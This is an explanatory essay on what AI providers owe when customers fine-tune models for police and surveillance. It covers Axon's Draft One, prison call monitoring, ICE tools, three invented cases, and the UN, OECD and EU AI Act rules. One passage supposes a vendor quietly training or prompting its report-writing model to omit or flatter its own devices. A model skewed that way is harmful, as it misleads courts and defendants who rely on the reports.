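# Fine-tuning AI models for lawful but objectionable uses: what providers owe when customers build surveillance and policing tools

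## How fine-tuned models reach police and surveillance users

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on chosen examples or rewards. It changes the model's behaviour by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Businesses use it to make a general language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, better at a narrow job such as summarising medical notes or sorting complaints. Some of them sell the fine-tuned model to police forces, prisons and immigration agencies. Much of what those agencies do with it is legal, but many people think it is wrong, and the company that trained the original model often can't see how the agencies use it.

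### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of an input and the output the customer wants for it, such as the transcript of a body-camera recording and the finished police report. The training program adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability it gives to the wanted output, word by word. For an input x and a wanted output y₁ … y_T, it lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all the words. After enough pairs, the model writes similar output for inputs that were not in the training data. It also picks up patterns that nobody chose. If the example reports never mention the weather, the model's reports will tend not to either.

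In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader, a program (sometimes a second language model) that scores answers, instead of finished text for the model to copy. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service the company is winding down, describes how the platform samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI recommends the method only for tasks on which qualified experts, working separately, would reach the same answer. A model that never succeeds at a task cannot learn it this way because it produces no successful answers to reward.

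Either method can update every weight in the model, but BigData Boutique, a consultancy, advises most teams to freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. The usual technique is LoRA, which Hu and colleagues published in 2021. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096). The model then computes with W + BA. Together, B and A contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as W. One host can therefore serve a hospital and a police department from the same base model, with a different small file attached for each.

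Microsoft, which rents out models through its cloud, distinguishes fine-tuning from two techniques that leave a model's weights unchanged. Prompt engineering means writing better instructions, and in retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches relevant documents and puts them into the prompt. A business can combine all three. An instruction to write in the third person changes a model's output, but only while the instruction is in the prompt. An engineering manager therefore goes too far in Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) when he or she writes that prompting and retrieval "do not change model behavior". Microsoft recommends fine-tuning for a fixed style or format, or when the necessary guidance is too long for a prompt. Fine-tuning can also let a cheaper model do the work of a more expensive one.

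For many police products, a long prompt with a few sample reports would work nearly as well as fine-tuning, so a rule that covers only fine-tuning jobs will miss many of them.

### Draft One and the chain behind it

Axon, the American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, began experimenting with AI-written reports after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to Microsoft's *Axon enhances public safety and cuts report-writing time in half* (2024), Axon had a prototype early in 2023 and released the product, Draft One, in April 2024. Draft One transcribes body-camera audio and turns the transcript into a draft narrative with bracketed gaps. The officer fills the gaps, corrects the text and signs off.

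The underlying model has changed at least once. 404 Media's *Here Is What Axon’s Bodycam Report Writing AI Looks Like* identified it at launch as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and by August 2025 Westword (2025), a Denver newspaper, was reporting that it was GPT-4o. It is not publicly known whether Axon fine-tunes either model. Noah Spitzer-Williams, who manages Axon's AI products, told Fortune (2024) that the company has "more knobs and dials" than a ChatGPT user and had turned down the "creativity dial". Police Magazine used "fine-tune" for the same adjustment, but it sounds like a change to temperature, a setting that involves no training. A language model gives each candidate next word a score z and picks words with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. A low T makes the model pick the most likely word nearly every time, but that word can still be false.

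It is also unclear how much time Draft One saves. Axon says it halves writing time for most officers and cuts it by up to 82 per cent at some agencies. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) reports that the criminologist Ian Adams compared time stamps in Manchester, New Hampshire, where only some officers had the tool, and found no improvement. Most of the officers believed it was faster. Manchester and Anchorage both dropped Draft One in 2024.

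Four parties are involved in producing each draft. OpenAI, the developer, trained the base model. Microsoft, the host, runs it on its own machines. Axon, the integrator, builds the product and sells it to the agency, which uses it.

Of the companies involved, OpenAI sees the least of how customers use its models through Microsoft's Foundry service. Microsoft assures these customers that their prompts, outputs and training data are not available to OpenAI, so OpenAI cannot check the transcripts for compliance with its terms. A developer's access depends on who runs the infrastructure. Anthropic's Claude models are also sold through Foundry, but they run on infrastructure that Anthropic manages, and Anthropic processes the prompts, according to an answer on Microsoft's support forum that cites company documentation.

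Microsoft, as host, can do more. It filters prompts and outputs, runs safety tests on tuned models, samples suspicious traffic for review, and can throttle or suspend an account. Under the terms in Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, customers also cannot download the weights of models tuned on the pay-as-you-go service. But the filters screen for harmful content, which an accurate report of a traffic stop does not contain. Approved customers can also have human review switched off, though automated review may continue.

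Axon chooses the model, writes the prompt and decides what records exist. In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, described how this affected the police department of Frederick, Colorado. A journalist had asked for the department's Draft One reports, and the department could not find them. Axon's representative first said that no filter for such reports existed, then exported the list from Axon's internal tracking. Axon does not keep the first drafts; a product manager explained that the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers.

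A police department can decline to buy the tool, and Axon lets it restrict use by type of incident or level of charge. But few departments are well placed to judge the software. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* reports that roughly three quarters of US agencies have fewer than 25 officers. People outside the chain can also block the product. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse any police narrative written with AI help.

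The chain can also be shorter, with no integrator. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, describes officers who tidy up a narrative with a free chatbot on a personal phone. The agency sees none of this, and the chatbot company receives the text but may not know that a police officer typed it.

### Tools for monitoring and analysis

Prison telephone companies took up AI early. In 2017, LeoTech began marketing Verus, a call-monitoring tool that uses Amazon's cloud and transcription services to flag keywords (The Marshall Project, 2025). During the pandemic, at least three states used Verus to search prisoners' calls for mentions of coronavirus, which shows how easily a monitoring tool can be repurposed once it is in place.

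Securus Technologies, another prison telephone company, has gone further and trained a model on its own recordings. Scripps News' *AI is now screening prison communications to forecast crimes* describes a system trained on years of inmates' texts, phone calls and video calls, which alerts human agents to signs of a planned crime. Securus trained one version on Texas calls alone. The company's president calls the system a large language model but has not publicly identified a base model, so outsiders cannot tell whether Securus fine-tuned another developer's model or which developer would have a say in how it is used. Prisoners know that the company records their calls, but probably not that it trains AI on them. In remarks to MIT Technology Review, reproduced by Prison Phone Justice, Bianca Tylek of the prison-rights group Worth Rises complained that Securus charges prisoners for the calls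 while it collects their data.

Federal immigration enforcement has comparable tools that use prompts and ordinary software, without any fine-tuning. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), law enforcement is the largest category among the AI uses that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported for 2025. One use in that category is a Palantir product that has handled tips from the public for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) since 2 May 2025. A commercial language model writes a short summary of each tip and recommends a case category from a fixed list. According to the inventory entry, DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, the model received no additional training on agency data. The same is true of ELITE, a second Palantir tool, which extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants so that deportation officers can find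 people.

### Lawful but objectionable

A lawful but objectionable use is one that no applicable law forbids but that many people consider wrong, for instance because it threatens privacy or civil liberties. An illegal use is simpler for a provider, which can point to the statute. Criminal misuse, such as a fraudster using a model to write phishing emails, is in principle simpler still, because the user hides the purpose and nobody defends it. The customer for a lawful but objectionable product, by contrast, is often a public authority that states its purpose openly and believes the work is good.

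Improving such products could answer some objections to them but not others. In *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a white paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2024) objected that language models are unreliable and biased, that AI drafts create problems for evidence and for officers' memories, and that the process lacks transparency. Better engineering and record-keeping could address part of this, and the King County prosecutors wrote that they hoped to accept AI-assisted reports one day. Opponents of the ICE tools object to their purpose. In an April 2026 letter published by the Office of Rep. Goldman (2026), members of Congress objected to Palantir's products because they "fuel" the administration's immigration enforcement, a complaint that a more accurate model would not resolve and might make worse.

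The definition sets no number for a "substantial body", and strong opposition does not prove the opponents right. Lawfulness also depends on place and date. When EFF published its investigation, the California Assembly was considering SB 524, a bill that would make police keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report. Draft One, as then designed, could not meet that requirement. A lawful tool may also serve operations whose legality is disputed, a point Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology raised about DHS in FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

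### The vendor's stake in the report

Jay Stanley, who wrote the ACLU white paper, later argued in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2026) that companies selling report-writing AI have an interest in what the reports contain. He cites a training slideshow in which Vigilant Solutions, a maker of automatic licence-plate readers, wrote that if officers could leave the reader out of a report, "that is what is recommended". Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now sells plate readers, body cameras, face recognition and an AI report writer. Axon sells Draft One as well as Tasers, drones and plate readers. Either company could train its model to omit its own devices or describe them favourably, much as Volkswagen wrote engine software that cheated on emissions tests.

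Stanley doubts that any vendor does this yet. The slideshow is decent evidence that one company had a motive some years ago, but it is not evidence about any model. A vendor could certainly do it with one line in a hidden prompt. Fine-tuning would be harder to detect because it leaves no such line to find. It could also happen unintentionally. If officers followed Vigilant's advice for years, a model tuned on their reports would learn to omit the device along with learning the house style. The host's filters would not catch the omission because they search for harmful text, not missing text. A defence lawyer could compare the report with the footage, but without a saved draft could not show whether the officer or the software left the device out.

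### One dataset, three products

Such products can be compared using an invented case in which the police department, base model and incident reports stay the same and only the product changes. An integrator obtains 40,000 past incident reports from one police department and uses a host's service to fine-tune a general language model on them. Each report gives the date, the place, the type of incident, the officer's narrative and the names of those involved, including victims, witnesses and people whom officers stopped and let go.

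In case A, the model drafts police reports. The integrator fine-tunes it on past narratives, each paired with the notes or transcript behind it, so that it can turn new notes into a draft in the department's style. An officer edits and signs the draft. Axon's Draft One is the nearest real product, though Axon may not fine-tune at all.

In case B, the model ranks incoming tips by urgency. The integrator pairs the first information recorded in each old report with a priority based on what the incident turned out to be. Staff read the highest-ranked tips first, so low-ranked tips wait. ICE's tip tool is similar but recommends a category instead of a rank.

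In case C the model ranks named people by likelihood of offending. The integrator groups the reports by person and trains the model to predict, from the earlier ones, whether a later report will name that person as a suspect. The department uses the resulting list of names and scores to decide whom to watch. ICE has a broadly similar tool, the "Hurricane Score", which Tech Policy Press describes as estimating how likely non-citizens in a monitoring programme are to "fail to comply". The model in case C is trained to predict police reports rather than offences. The reports omit crimes that the police never heard of and include suspects who turned out to be innocent.

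## Whether a provider answers for a customer's lawful use

In each of the three invented cases, the police department may be acting within the law, and so may every company that helped to build its model. Opponents still tend to blame the companies along with the police. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The provider's help contributes materially to the use.
2. The provider knows what the use is, or should know.
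3. The provider could refuse at a cost it can bear.
4. The use is wrong, although it is lawful.
5. Therefore the provider ought to refuse, or to set conditions that would make the use acceptable.

The conclusion leaves providers many options short of refusal. A provider could, for example, agree to case A, the report-writing model, on the condition that the department keeps every first draft. Each premise faces a reasonable objection, and the one about democracy is the hardest to answer.

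### If someone else would supply the model anyway

A common defence of a sale is that refusing would change nothing, because a department that can't get a model from one company will get it from another or download one.

This defence conflates two claims. One is that a provider has not really contributed if another would have taken its place. That is hard to believe. If a locksmith knowingly lets a stalker into a flat, he has contributed to what follows, even if another locksmith across the road would have done the same.

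The other claim is that refusal is pointless. Suppose a use does harm H with the provider's model. If the provider refuses, the customer finds a substitute with probability s, and the substitute does harm H′. Refusing then prevents an expected harm of H − sH′. With a perfect substitute (s = 1 and H′ = H), this is zero. If the substitute arrives a year late, H′ is smaller than H and refusal prevents some harm. But H′ can also be larger than H, because a department that loses a well-tested model for ranking tips may buy a worse one. If s is 0.8 and the worse model does 1.5 times the harm, H − sH′ is H − 1.2H, so refusing increases expected harm by a fifth of H.

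Nobody can estimate these numbers with much confidence. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, reported in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) that only a few large businesses design and develop AI, so public buyers have limited choice and often get locked into a single vendor. This suggests that s is lower than the defence assumes, at least for the strongest models, though the panel added that open-source efforts are widening the choice.

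The defence that another company would supply the model anyway can also be self-fulfilling. If five companies could supply it and each expects the others to do so if it refuses, all five will sell, and each will have been right about the others. One public refusal might make the rest reconsider, but the company that refuses can't count on that.

Some people would refuse to supply a tool even if the customer were certain to get an equivalent one elsewhere, because they don't want to take part in something they think is wrong. That reason is coherent, but refusing in that case does nothing for the person the police are watching. When a customer could easily go elsewhere, a provider may achieve more by setting conditions the customer will accept. The availability of substitutes therefore matters when choosing between refusing and setting conditions, but it does not excuse taking part without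 conditions.

### What a provider can know

A general language model has too many uses for its developer to follow them all. Much of this ignorance is real. OpenAI, for instance, cannot see what Microsoft's Foundry customers send to OpenAI's models.

Providers also partly choose how much they know about what their customers do. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, academics and civil-society groups. Speakers pointed out that AI companies' decisions about data retention and product design largely determine what data they hold about their users. A provider that avoids seeing its customers' data so that it can later plead ignorance has a poor excuse. Most providers have better motives for limiting their access, since hospitals and law firms want confidentiality too.

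More logging would create its own risk, because governments can demand whatever a company keeps. Abdalla describes an American case in which the government sought to identify a ChatGPT user from particular prompts. The request was narrow and helped solve a child-safety case. Still, a provider that stored every prompt to catch customers engaged in surveillance would create a collection that police could search.

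A provider can learn enough without reading everything. The OECD's voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) accepts that a company with a general-purpose model may have links to harm through hundreds or thousands of business relationships, and recommends starting where the risk is greatest. It suggests, for example, a short questionnaire for every new system and closer study only of those that show signs of high risk. Its examples of high-risk uses, collected from other frameworks, include surveillance, crime forecasting and predictive policing. By this standard, a host should know that an integrator sells to the police and what its product does, but need not read all 40,000 incident reports.

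Fine-tuning makes it harder for a host to claim it didn't know the customer's purpose, because the customer has to spell out the task in the training data. Anyone at the host who looked at ten training examples from case C, the model that ranks people, would understand what it was for. With a prompt-based product, the host may have to infer the purpose from scattered requests.

### What refusing costs

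A provider that turns down police work loses revenue to a less careful competitor. If this happens often enough, the careful companies end up smaller and have less say in how police use AI. The sums can be large. According to *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, an essay by the civil-liberties group Privacy International, the Pentagon has offered contracts worth $200 million to companies such as Anthropic, Google and xAI. A customer that large can also make refusal expensive, as Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon showed.

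Few fine-tuning jobs are like that. A large developer or host can easily bear losing one integrator with one police department, because that customer is a tiny part of its business. But an integrator that sells only to police may have to close down if it refuses them.

Refusal can also deprive the public of a benefit. If the model in case B ranks tips well, staff reach a person in danger sooner. Suppliers to the police make a similar argument about saving officers' time, as Axon does for Draft One, although it is in doubt whether Draft One saves any. A provider should ask for evidence of such benefits before counting them.

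A provider usually gives up much less by setting conditions than by refusing the work. Keeping first drafts, for example, takes a little storage and perhaps some effort to persuade a customer who would rather not have them. A provider that could have asked for this cannot justify its failure to ask by pointing to the value of the whole contract.

### Who decides what police may do

Most people would agree that a lawful use can be wrong. A United Nations report describes state institutions using AI surveillance for the "over-policing" of marginalised neighbourhoods and for tracking irregular migration, much of which may be legal. It is harder to decide whether a company should act on its own judgment that a lawful use is wrong.

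In a democracy, voters grant police powers through legislatures, and courts limit them. An AI company's executives answer to its owners. If they withhold a tool from a lawful investigation because they disapprove of the investigation, they make policy for people who never chose them. The objection holds even when the company is right, since someone who thinks case C is a terrible idea can still think the city council should be the one to stop it. And if companies may block deportations on principle, other companies may one day block tax enforcement or labour inspections based on their own principles.

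One reply is that a company doesn't forbid anything by declining to sell. The department can still buy elsewhere, hire its own programmers or ask the legislature to compel a sale. This is fair, but a defender of refusal can't rely fully on both this reply and the reply to the substitution defence. A refusal has real effects if only a few companies can supply the model, but then it starts to look like a veto. If many companies can supply it, refusal doesn't threaten democracy or protect anyone much.

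A more promising approach is to look at how the use came to be lawful. A legislature may have debated the use, authorised it and written safeguards, or the use may be lawful only because nobody has legislated, leaving a police chief's approval of the purchase as the only decision anyone made. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights found that public buyers often lack technical expertise and have little time to question vendors' claims. It also noted that governments mostly analyse harm after it has happened. Its example is the Dutch government's System Risk Indication, a tool for detecting benefit fraud, which a court stopped in 2020 after the government had already put it to use.

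Elected officials also disagree with one another, so a provider that wants to leave the decision to government still has to choose which part of government to follow. Members of Congress object to the Palantir tools that DHS buys, and King County's prosecutors refuse the AI-assisted reports that some police departments pay for.

Privacy International sees a further problem when governments act more as customers and business partners of AI companies than as their regulators. Such a government has a stake in the tools it ought to control. But the group also worries about the market power of the leading AI companies and about public services becoming "private black boxes". That worry also supports the democratic objection, because a company that can decide which public services run on its model has a great deal of power over the public.

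The UN Human Rights Office gives states the main role. In a June 2026 report, it recommended that states refrain from using AI in law enforcement, or prohibit its use, where they cannot effectively mitigate the risks, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. For higher-risk uses, it wants supervisory authorities to have powers to investigate and enforce, including by requiring independent audits, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. Where states do this, companies need to rely less on their own judgement.

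All this gives a provider good reason to defer when an elected body has openly authorised a particular use, courts can review it, and the remaining dispute is about whether the policy is wise. The provider has much less reason to defer when a department has bought the tool quietly. It can also strengthen democratic control by requiring the department to announce that it uses the tool and to keep records of the output, so that councillors and judges can examine how the tool is used. Microsoft took a related position in June 2020, when its president, Brad Smith, said that the company would not sell face recognition to US police until a national law governed it.

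Deference has a limit, though, because a majority can vote to violate someone's rights.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

The main international standard for companies in this position is the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 2011. Under the principles, a company has a responsibility "over and above compliance with national laws", whether or not the state meets its own obligations. This responsibility is separate from legal liability, which national law defines. The principles cover harm to internationally recognised human rights, including privacy and fair trial. They are narrower than the fourth premise because they don't cover a use that many people dislike but that infringes nobody's rights.

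What a company should do depends on how it relates to the harm.

| Relation | When it applies | What the company should do | Remedy for the people harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causing | The company's own activity does the harm | Stop or prevent the harm | Provide it or cooperate in it |
| Contributing | The company's activity helps or encourages someone else to do the harm | Stop its contribution and use its leverage to reduce the harm that remains | Provide it or cooperate in it |
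| Directly linked | The company has not contributed, but a business relationship connects its product or service to the harm | Use its leverage, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider leaving if that fails | No duty to provide it, though the company may help |

A host that leaked witnesses' names from one customer's training data to another customer would cause harm to the witnesses' privacy. If the police wrongly put someone under surveillance because of the list in case C, the integrator that built the list would have contributed to the harm. A developer that trained the base model years earlier and knew nothing of the product would probably only be linked to it.

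Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever does the harm. A linked company with little leverage can achieve less, but it is still linked. Hosts tend to have plenty of leverage because they can stop running the tuned model. The OECD, whose guidance uses the same three relations, suggests that a company can still exert leverage after a sale by restricting services that the system needs, such as updates, customer support or servers. A company with too little leverage can offer incentives or join forces with others, though competition law limits what competing providers may agree among themselves.

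If none of this works, the company should consider ending the relationship. The United Nations makes some allowance for a "crucial" relationship, one that provides something essential to the business for which there is no reasonable alternative source. A single police integrator is not crucial to a large host in this sense. Even in a crucial relationship, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change, and as long as it stays it should be able to show continuing efforts to reduce the harm. John Ruggie (2016), who led the drafting of the UN principles, wrote in a letter that termination "must be an option", particularly for severe abuses with no progress in a reasonable time. The OECD calls termination a last resort but also allows a company to leave immediately if the harm is severe enough.

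Where national law conflicts with human rights, the OECD advises companies to negotiate their commitments before deployment, and to consider staying out of places where they cannot respect those rights. Two groups have criticised this guidance, though neither asks companies to defer more to governments. The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, finds it far too weak on companies that serve states that imprison dissidents. OECD Watch, a civil-society coalition, is milder in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It considers the guidance a useful resource but is disappointed that the text does not identify more of the risks.

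### Whether help with fine-tuning is a contribution

Whether a provider contributes to harm or is merely linked to it matters because only a contributor has to help provide a remedy. A provider may be a contributor even if the police, and not its own staff, use the model. The UN Human Rights Office's B-Tech project on technology companies says in *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) that a company may be causing or contributing to harm even when a third party does the harm with its product. It adds that the company should examine how it designs, promotes, sells and licenses that product.

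The OECD adds that a contribution must be substantial. It gives the example of a company that sells AI software for monitoring workers. One customer, with a reported record of unlawful union-busting, uses the software to identify and dismiss employees who are organising a union. The seller has contributed to the harm because the software's intended use was likely to cause harm, its design lacked sufficient safeguards and the customer's record made harm more likely. In a variation, the seller gives an academic institution access for a study of productivity, and the institution also uses the software to monitor its own employees without their informed consent. Here the seller has not contributed, because the stated purpose was unlikely to cause harm and the seller had no reason to regard the institution as high-risk.

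The seller in that example designed the whole product, so applying the example to fine-tuning takes some judgement. Suppose the integrator in case C uploads a file to a self-serve website, pays by card and gets a tuned model, and nobody at the host looks at the data. Suppose instead that the host's engineers work with the integrator for two months. They decide how to group the reports by person, choose which later reports count as a correct prediction, and test the scores.

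The engineers have contributed on any plausible reading, because they knew what the list was for and the names at the top depend on their decisions. The self-serve host is linked, because it supplied a general service whose ordinary use is harmless to a customer it had no particular reason to suspect. This makes it closer to the seller in the academic example.

If a newspaper describes the product and the host keeps running it without acting, the OECD would say that the link may become a contribution over time. A host that never asks a known police contractor what it is building is also in a weak position, because the United Nations counts omissions among a company's activities.

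A provider's responsibility is better judged by what its help added to the harmful part of the product, and what it knew or could easily have found out, than by the amount of help alone. Engineers who spend two months removing victims' and witnesses' names from the data for case A have done a lot of work, but they have made the product less harmful. Close involvement also gives a provider leverage, because its engineers can decline to group the reports by person. If all help counted against a provider, the safest commercial policy would be to automate everything and ask no questions. By this test, the self-serve host in case C is less responsible than the engineers, but it still bears some responsibility because it could have learned the purpose from a brief look at the data.

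### Reports, tips and people

Case A gives a provider little reason to refuse. The main danger is that an officer signs a draft containing a false statement and a court relies on it, which could deny someone a fair trial. Refusing to tune the model would prevent very little, since a good prompt would work nearly as well. The provider can instead require the integrator to keep first drafts, tell the defence that AI was used, and remove names from the training data where the model doesn't need them. If the integrator won't keep drafts because they might be awkward in court, the provider has a reason to refuse.

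In case B, the harm falls on the person whose tip waits too long. Some tips would wait without the model too, so the model's ranking should be compared with the order in which staff read tips now, which may be worse. The priorities in the training data depend on what officers found, so if they investigated less thoroughly in some neighbourhoods, the model may learn to rank tips from there too low. Before launch, the provider should ask for a test of this and for a maximum waiting time, so that staff eventually read every tip whatever its score. If the host's own engineers set the priorities and a badly ranked tip leads to an injury, the host has probably contributed to the harm and should help remedy it.

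The argument for responsibility is strongest in Case C. The host can tell the purpose from the data. The harm falls on named people, including some whom officers stopped and let go, and they may never learn that they have a score. Officers who watch them more closely will write more reports about them, which will seem to confirm the model's scores. Conditions can do little about this, because the product's purpose is to rank people. A provider ought to refuse the job. A public vote by the city council would strengthen the department's case, but it would not make a violation of rights acceptable, and the provider has no duty to take part unless a law compels it.

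The department might still make the list if the provider refused. In an afternoon, an analyst could write a simple program that counts how often each person appears in past reports, and it might rank people almost as well as the language model. The provider would have avoided contributing to the list, but the people on it would still need a court or a legislature to remove them.

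## What the law requires of the provider and of the customer who fine-tunes

Legislators in the European Union have already dealt with lists like the one in case C, the model that ranks people, but most American legislators have not. European rules also divide responsibility between the company that trains a model and the customer that changes it, which American law hardly does.

The main European law is the AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It applies to companies that sell AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based (see Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American integrator must comply if it sells a report-writing tool to police in Lyon, but need not if it sells the tool only in Denver.

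The AI Act distinguishes a model, such as GPT-4o, from a system, which is a finished product such as Draft One. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses a system, such as a police force, is a deployer, and a force that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer.

### Duties in force and duties postponed

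Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which moved the start to 2 December 2027 for police systems and the other uses in Annex III of the Act. The legislators delayed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment did not defer the Act's original bans or the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe pointed out in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026).

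Many police tools will have longer than that, because a high-risk system already on the market on 2 December 2027 has to meet the new requirements only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Union applies this rule to each type and model, not each copy, so one early sale covers later copies. An integrator that sells its tool to one force in November 2027 could keep selling it to other forces until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements. It is unclear whether tuning the model again on another force's reports would count as a significant change.

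Data-protection law applies in the meantime. Under the EU's 2016 directive on police data, an integrator may process a police force's reports only under a contract and on the force's instructions, and it needs the force's written permission before passing them to a host. If it wants to use the same reports to build a product for other forces, it is pursuing its own purposes and needs its own legal basis, which may be hard to find for witnesses' names.

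### Police uses that the EU bans

Article 5 of the Act bans some uses, and the original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The ban closest to case C forbids companies from selling, and police from using, a system that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means any automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their behaviour. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

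The ban does not cover all crime forecasting, as the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, stresses. It does not apply to a map of where burglaries are likely, because such a map does not name anyone.

Three other bans on biometric practices affect police. Nobody may build face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras. Nobody may use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, though police may still sort biometric data they hold lawfully. Police may not use live face recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Each exceptional use normally needs advance approval from a court or an independent authority. The ban on live face recognition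 covers only its use, so selling the software does not break it.

The Act's bans on police uses, such as predictive policing, lack a rule on general-purpose systems that a newer ban includes. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company can break that ban by selling a general-purpose system without reasonable safeguards, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. The European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* partly fill the gap for police uses. In a section on general-purpose systems, the Commission expects providers to take feasible precautions against foreseeable banned uses and to exclude those uses by contract.

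Fines for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Act's rules on market surveillance, which give national authorities most of their powers, started to apply only in August 2026, which helps explain the lack of announcements.

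### High-risk police systems

Most police AI that the Act regulates is high-risk rather than banned. Annex III, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces in full, covers systems that police or their contractors intend to use to:

- assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime;
- serve as a polygraph or similar tool;
- evaluate the reliability of evidence;
- assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending, if not solely by profiling, or assess personality traits or past criminal behaviour;
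- profile people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes.

A separate entry on migration includes systems that assess the security or irregular migration risk a person poses, so a European version of ICE's Hurricane Score would probably be high-risk.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, a page on the Commission's help site for companies, applies the list to examples. Software that flags people online for possible extremist affiliation is high-risk, and so is software that picks out potential suspects from witness descriptions. Crime maps that do not profile individuals fall outside the list. Number-plate readers also fall outside it because they identify vehicles, although the Commission concedes that stored plate data can reveal where a person has travelled. Another excluded example is a program that reads police reports, including descriptions of suspects and victims,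 and links crimes that the same offender may have committed.

A company therefore can't use the high-risk list as a list of objectionable uses. Plate readers are not on it, though they are among the most disputed surveillance tools in the United States. The classification may also change, because the European Commission issued its fuller guidance, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), as a draft for consultation.

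Some systems that match an entry are exempt from the duties because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. One of the Commission's examples is a program that sorts a person's prior convictions and probation reports into a case file for an officer. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

From December 2027, the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and show before the sale that the system meets the requirements. For most police systems, the provider does this compliance assessment itself, with no outside inspector. The police force must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use.

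None of this applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. An intelligence agency could buy the list in case C for such a purpose without breaking the Act. But ordinary policing does not count as national security. If a police force later uses the same system in criminal investigations, the Act applies to that use.

### When the customer becomes the provider

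An integrator that builds a police product on a bare model and sells it under its own name has developed a new system, and is that system's provider under the AI Act from the start. If it builds on a finished product such as a chat assistant, Article 25 usually makes it the provider too. According to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a customer becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

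An integrator that uses only a long prompt to turn a general assistant into a tool for ranking suspects has changed the assistant's purpose as much as one that fine-tunes it for a month. A rule based on change of purpose therefore covers cases that a rule limited to fine-tuning would miss.

Under the AI Act, the original company then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. It has to hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain known limitations and failures, and give technical access for testing. The 2026 amendment added fines for companies that don't. A company can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

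That exemption is reasonable, since a provider shouldn't have to help a customer who is breaking the contract. But it also covers a provider that bans high-risk uses, sells to a known police contractor anyway and never asks about the product.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between a high-risk system's provider, as the AI Act defines the term, and any company that supplies a model, tools or services for the system. A host that sells fine-tuning to a police integrator would need one. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. For police systems, all of Article 25 applies from December 2027.

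Since 2 August 2025 (AI Act Service Desk, 2025), developers of general-purpose models have had to give integrators, the companies that build on their models, the information they need. This includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its technical limits, and the type and origin of its training data. For models already on the market by then, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Most open-source models are exempt. The duty does not require integrators to tell developers what they are building.

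### The one-third threshold

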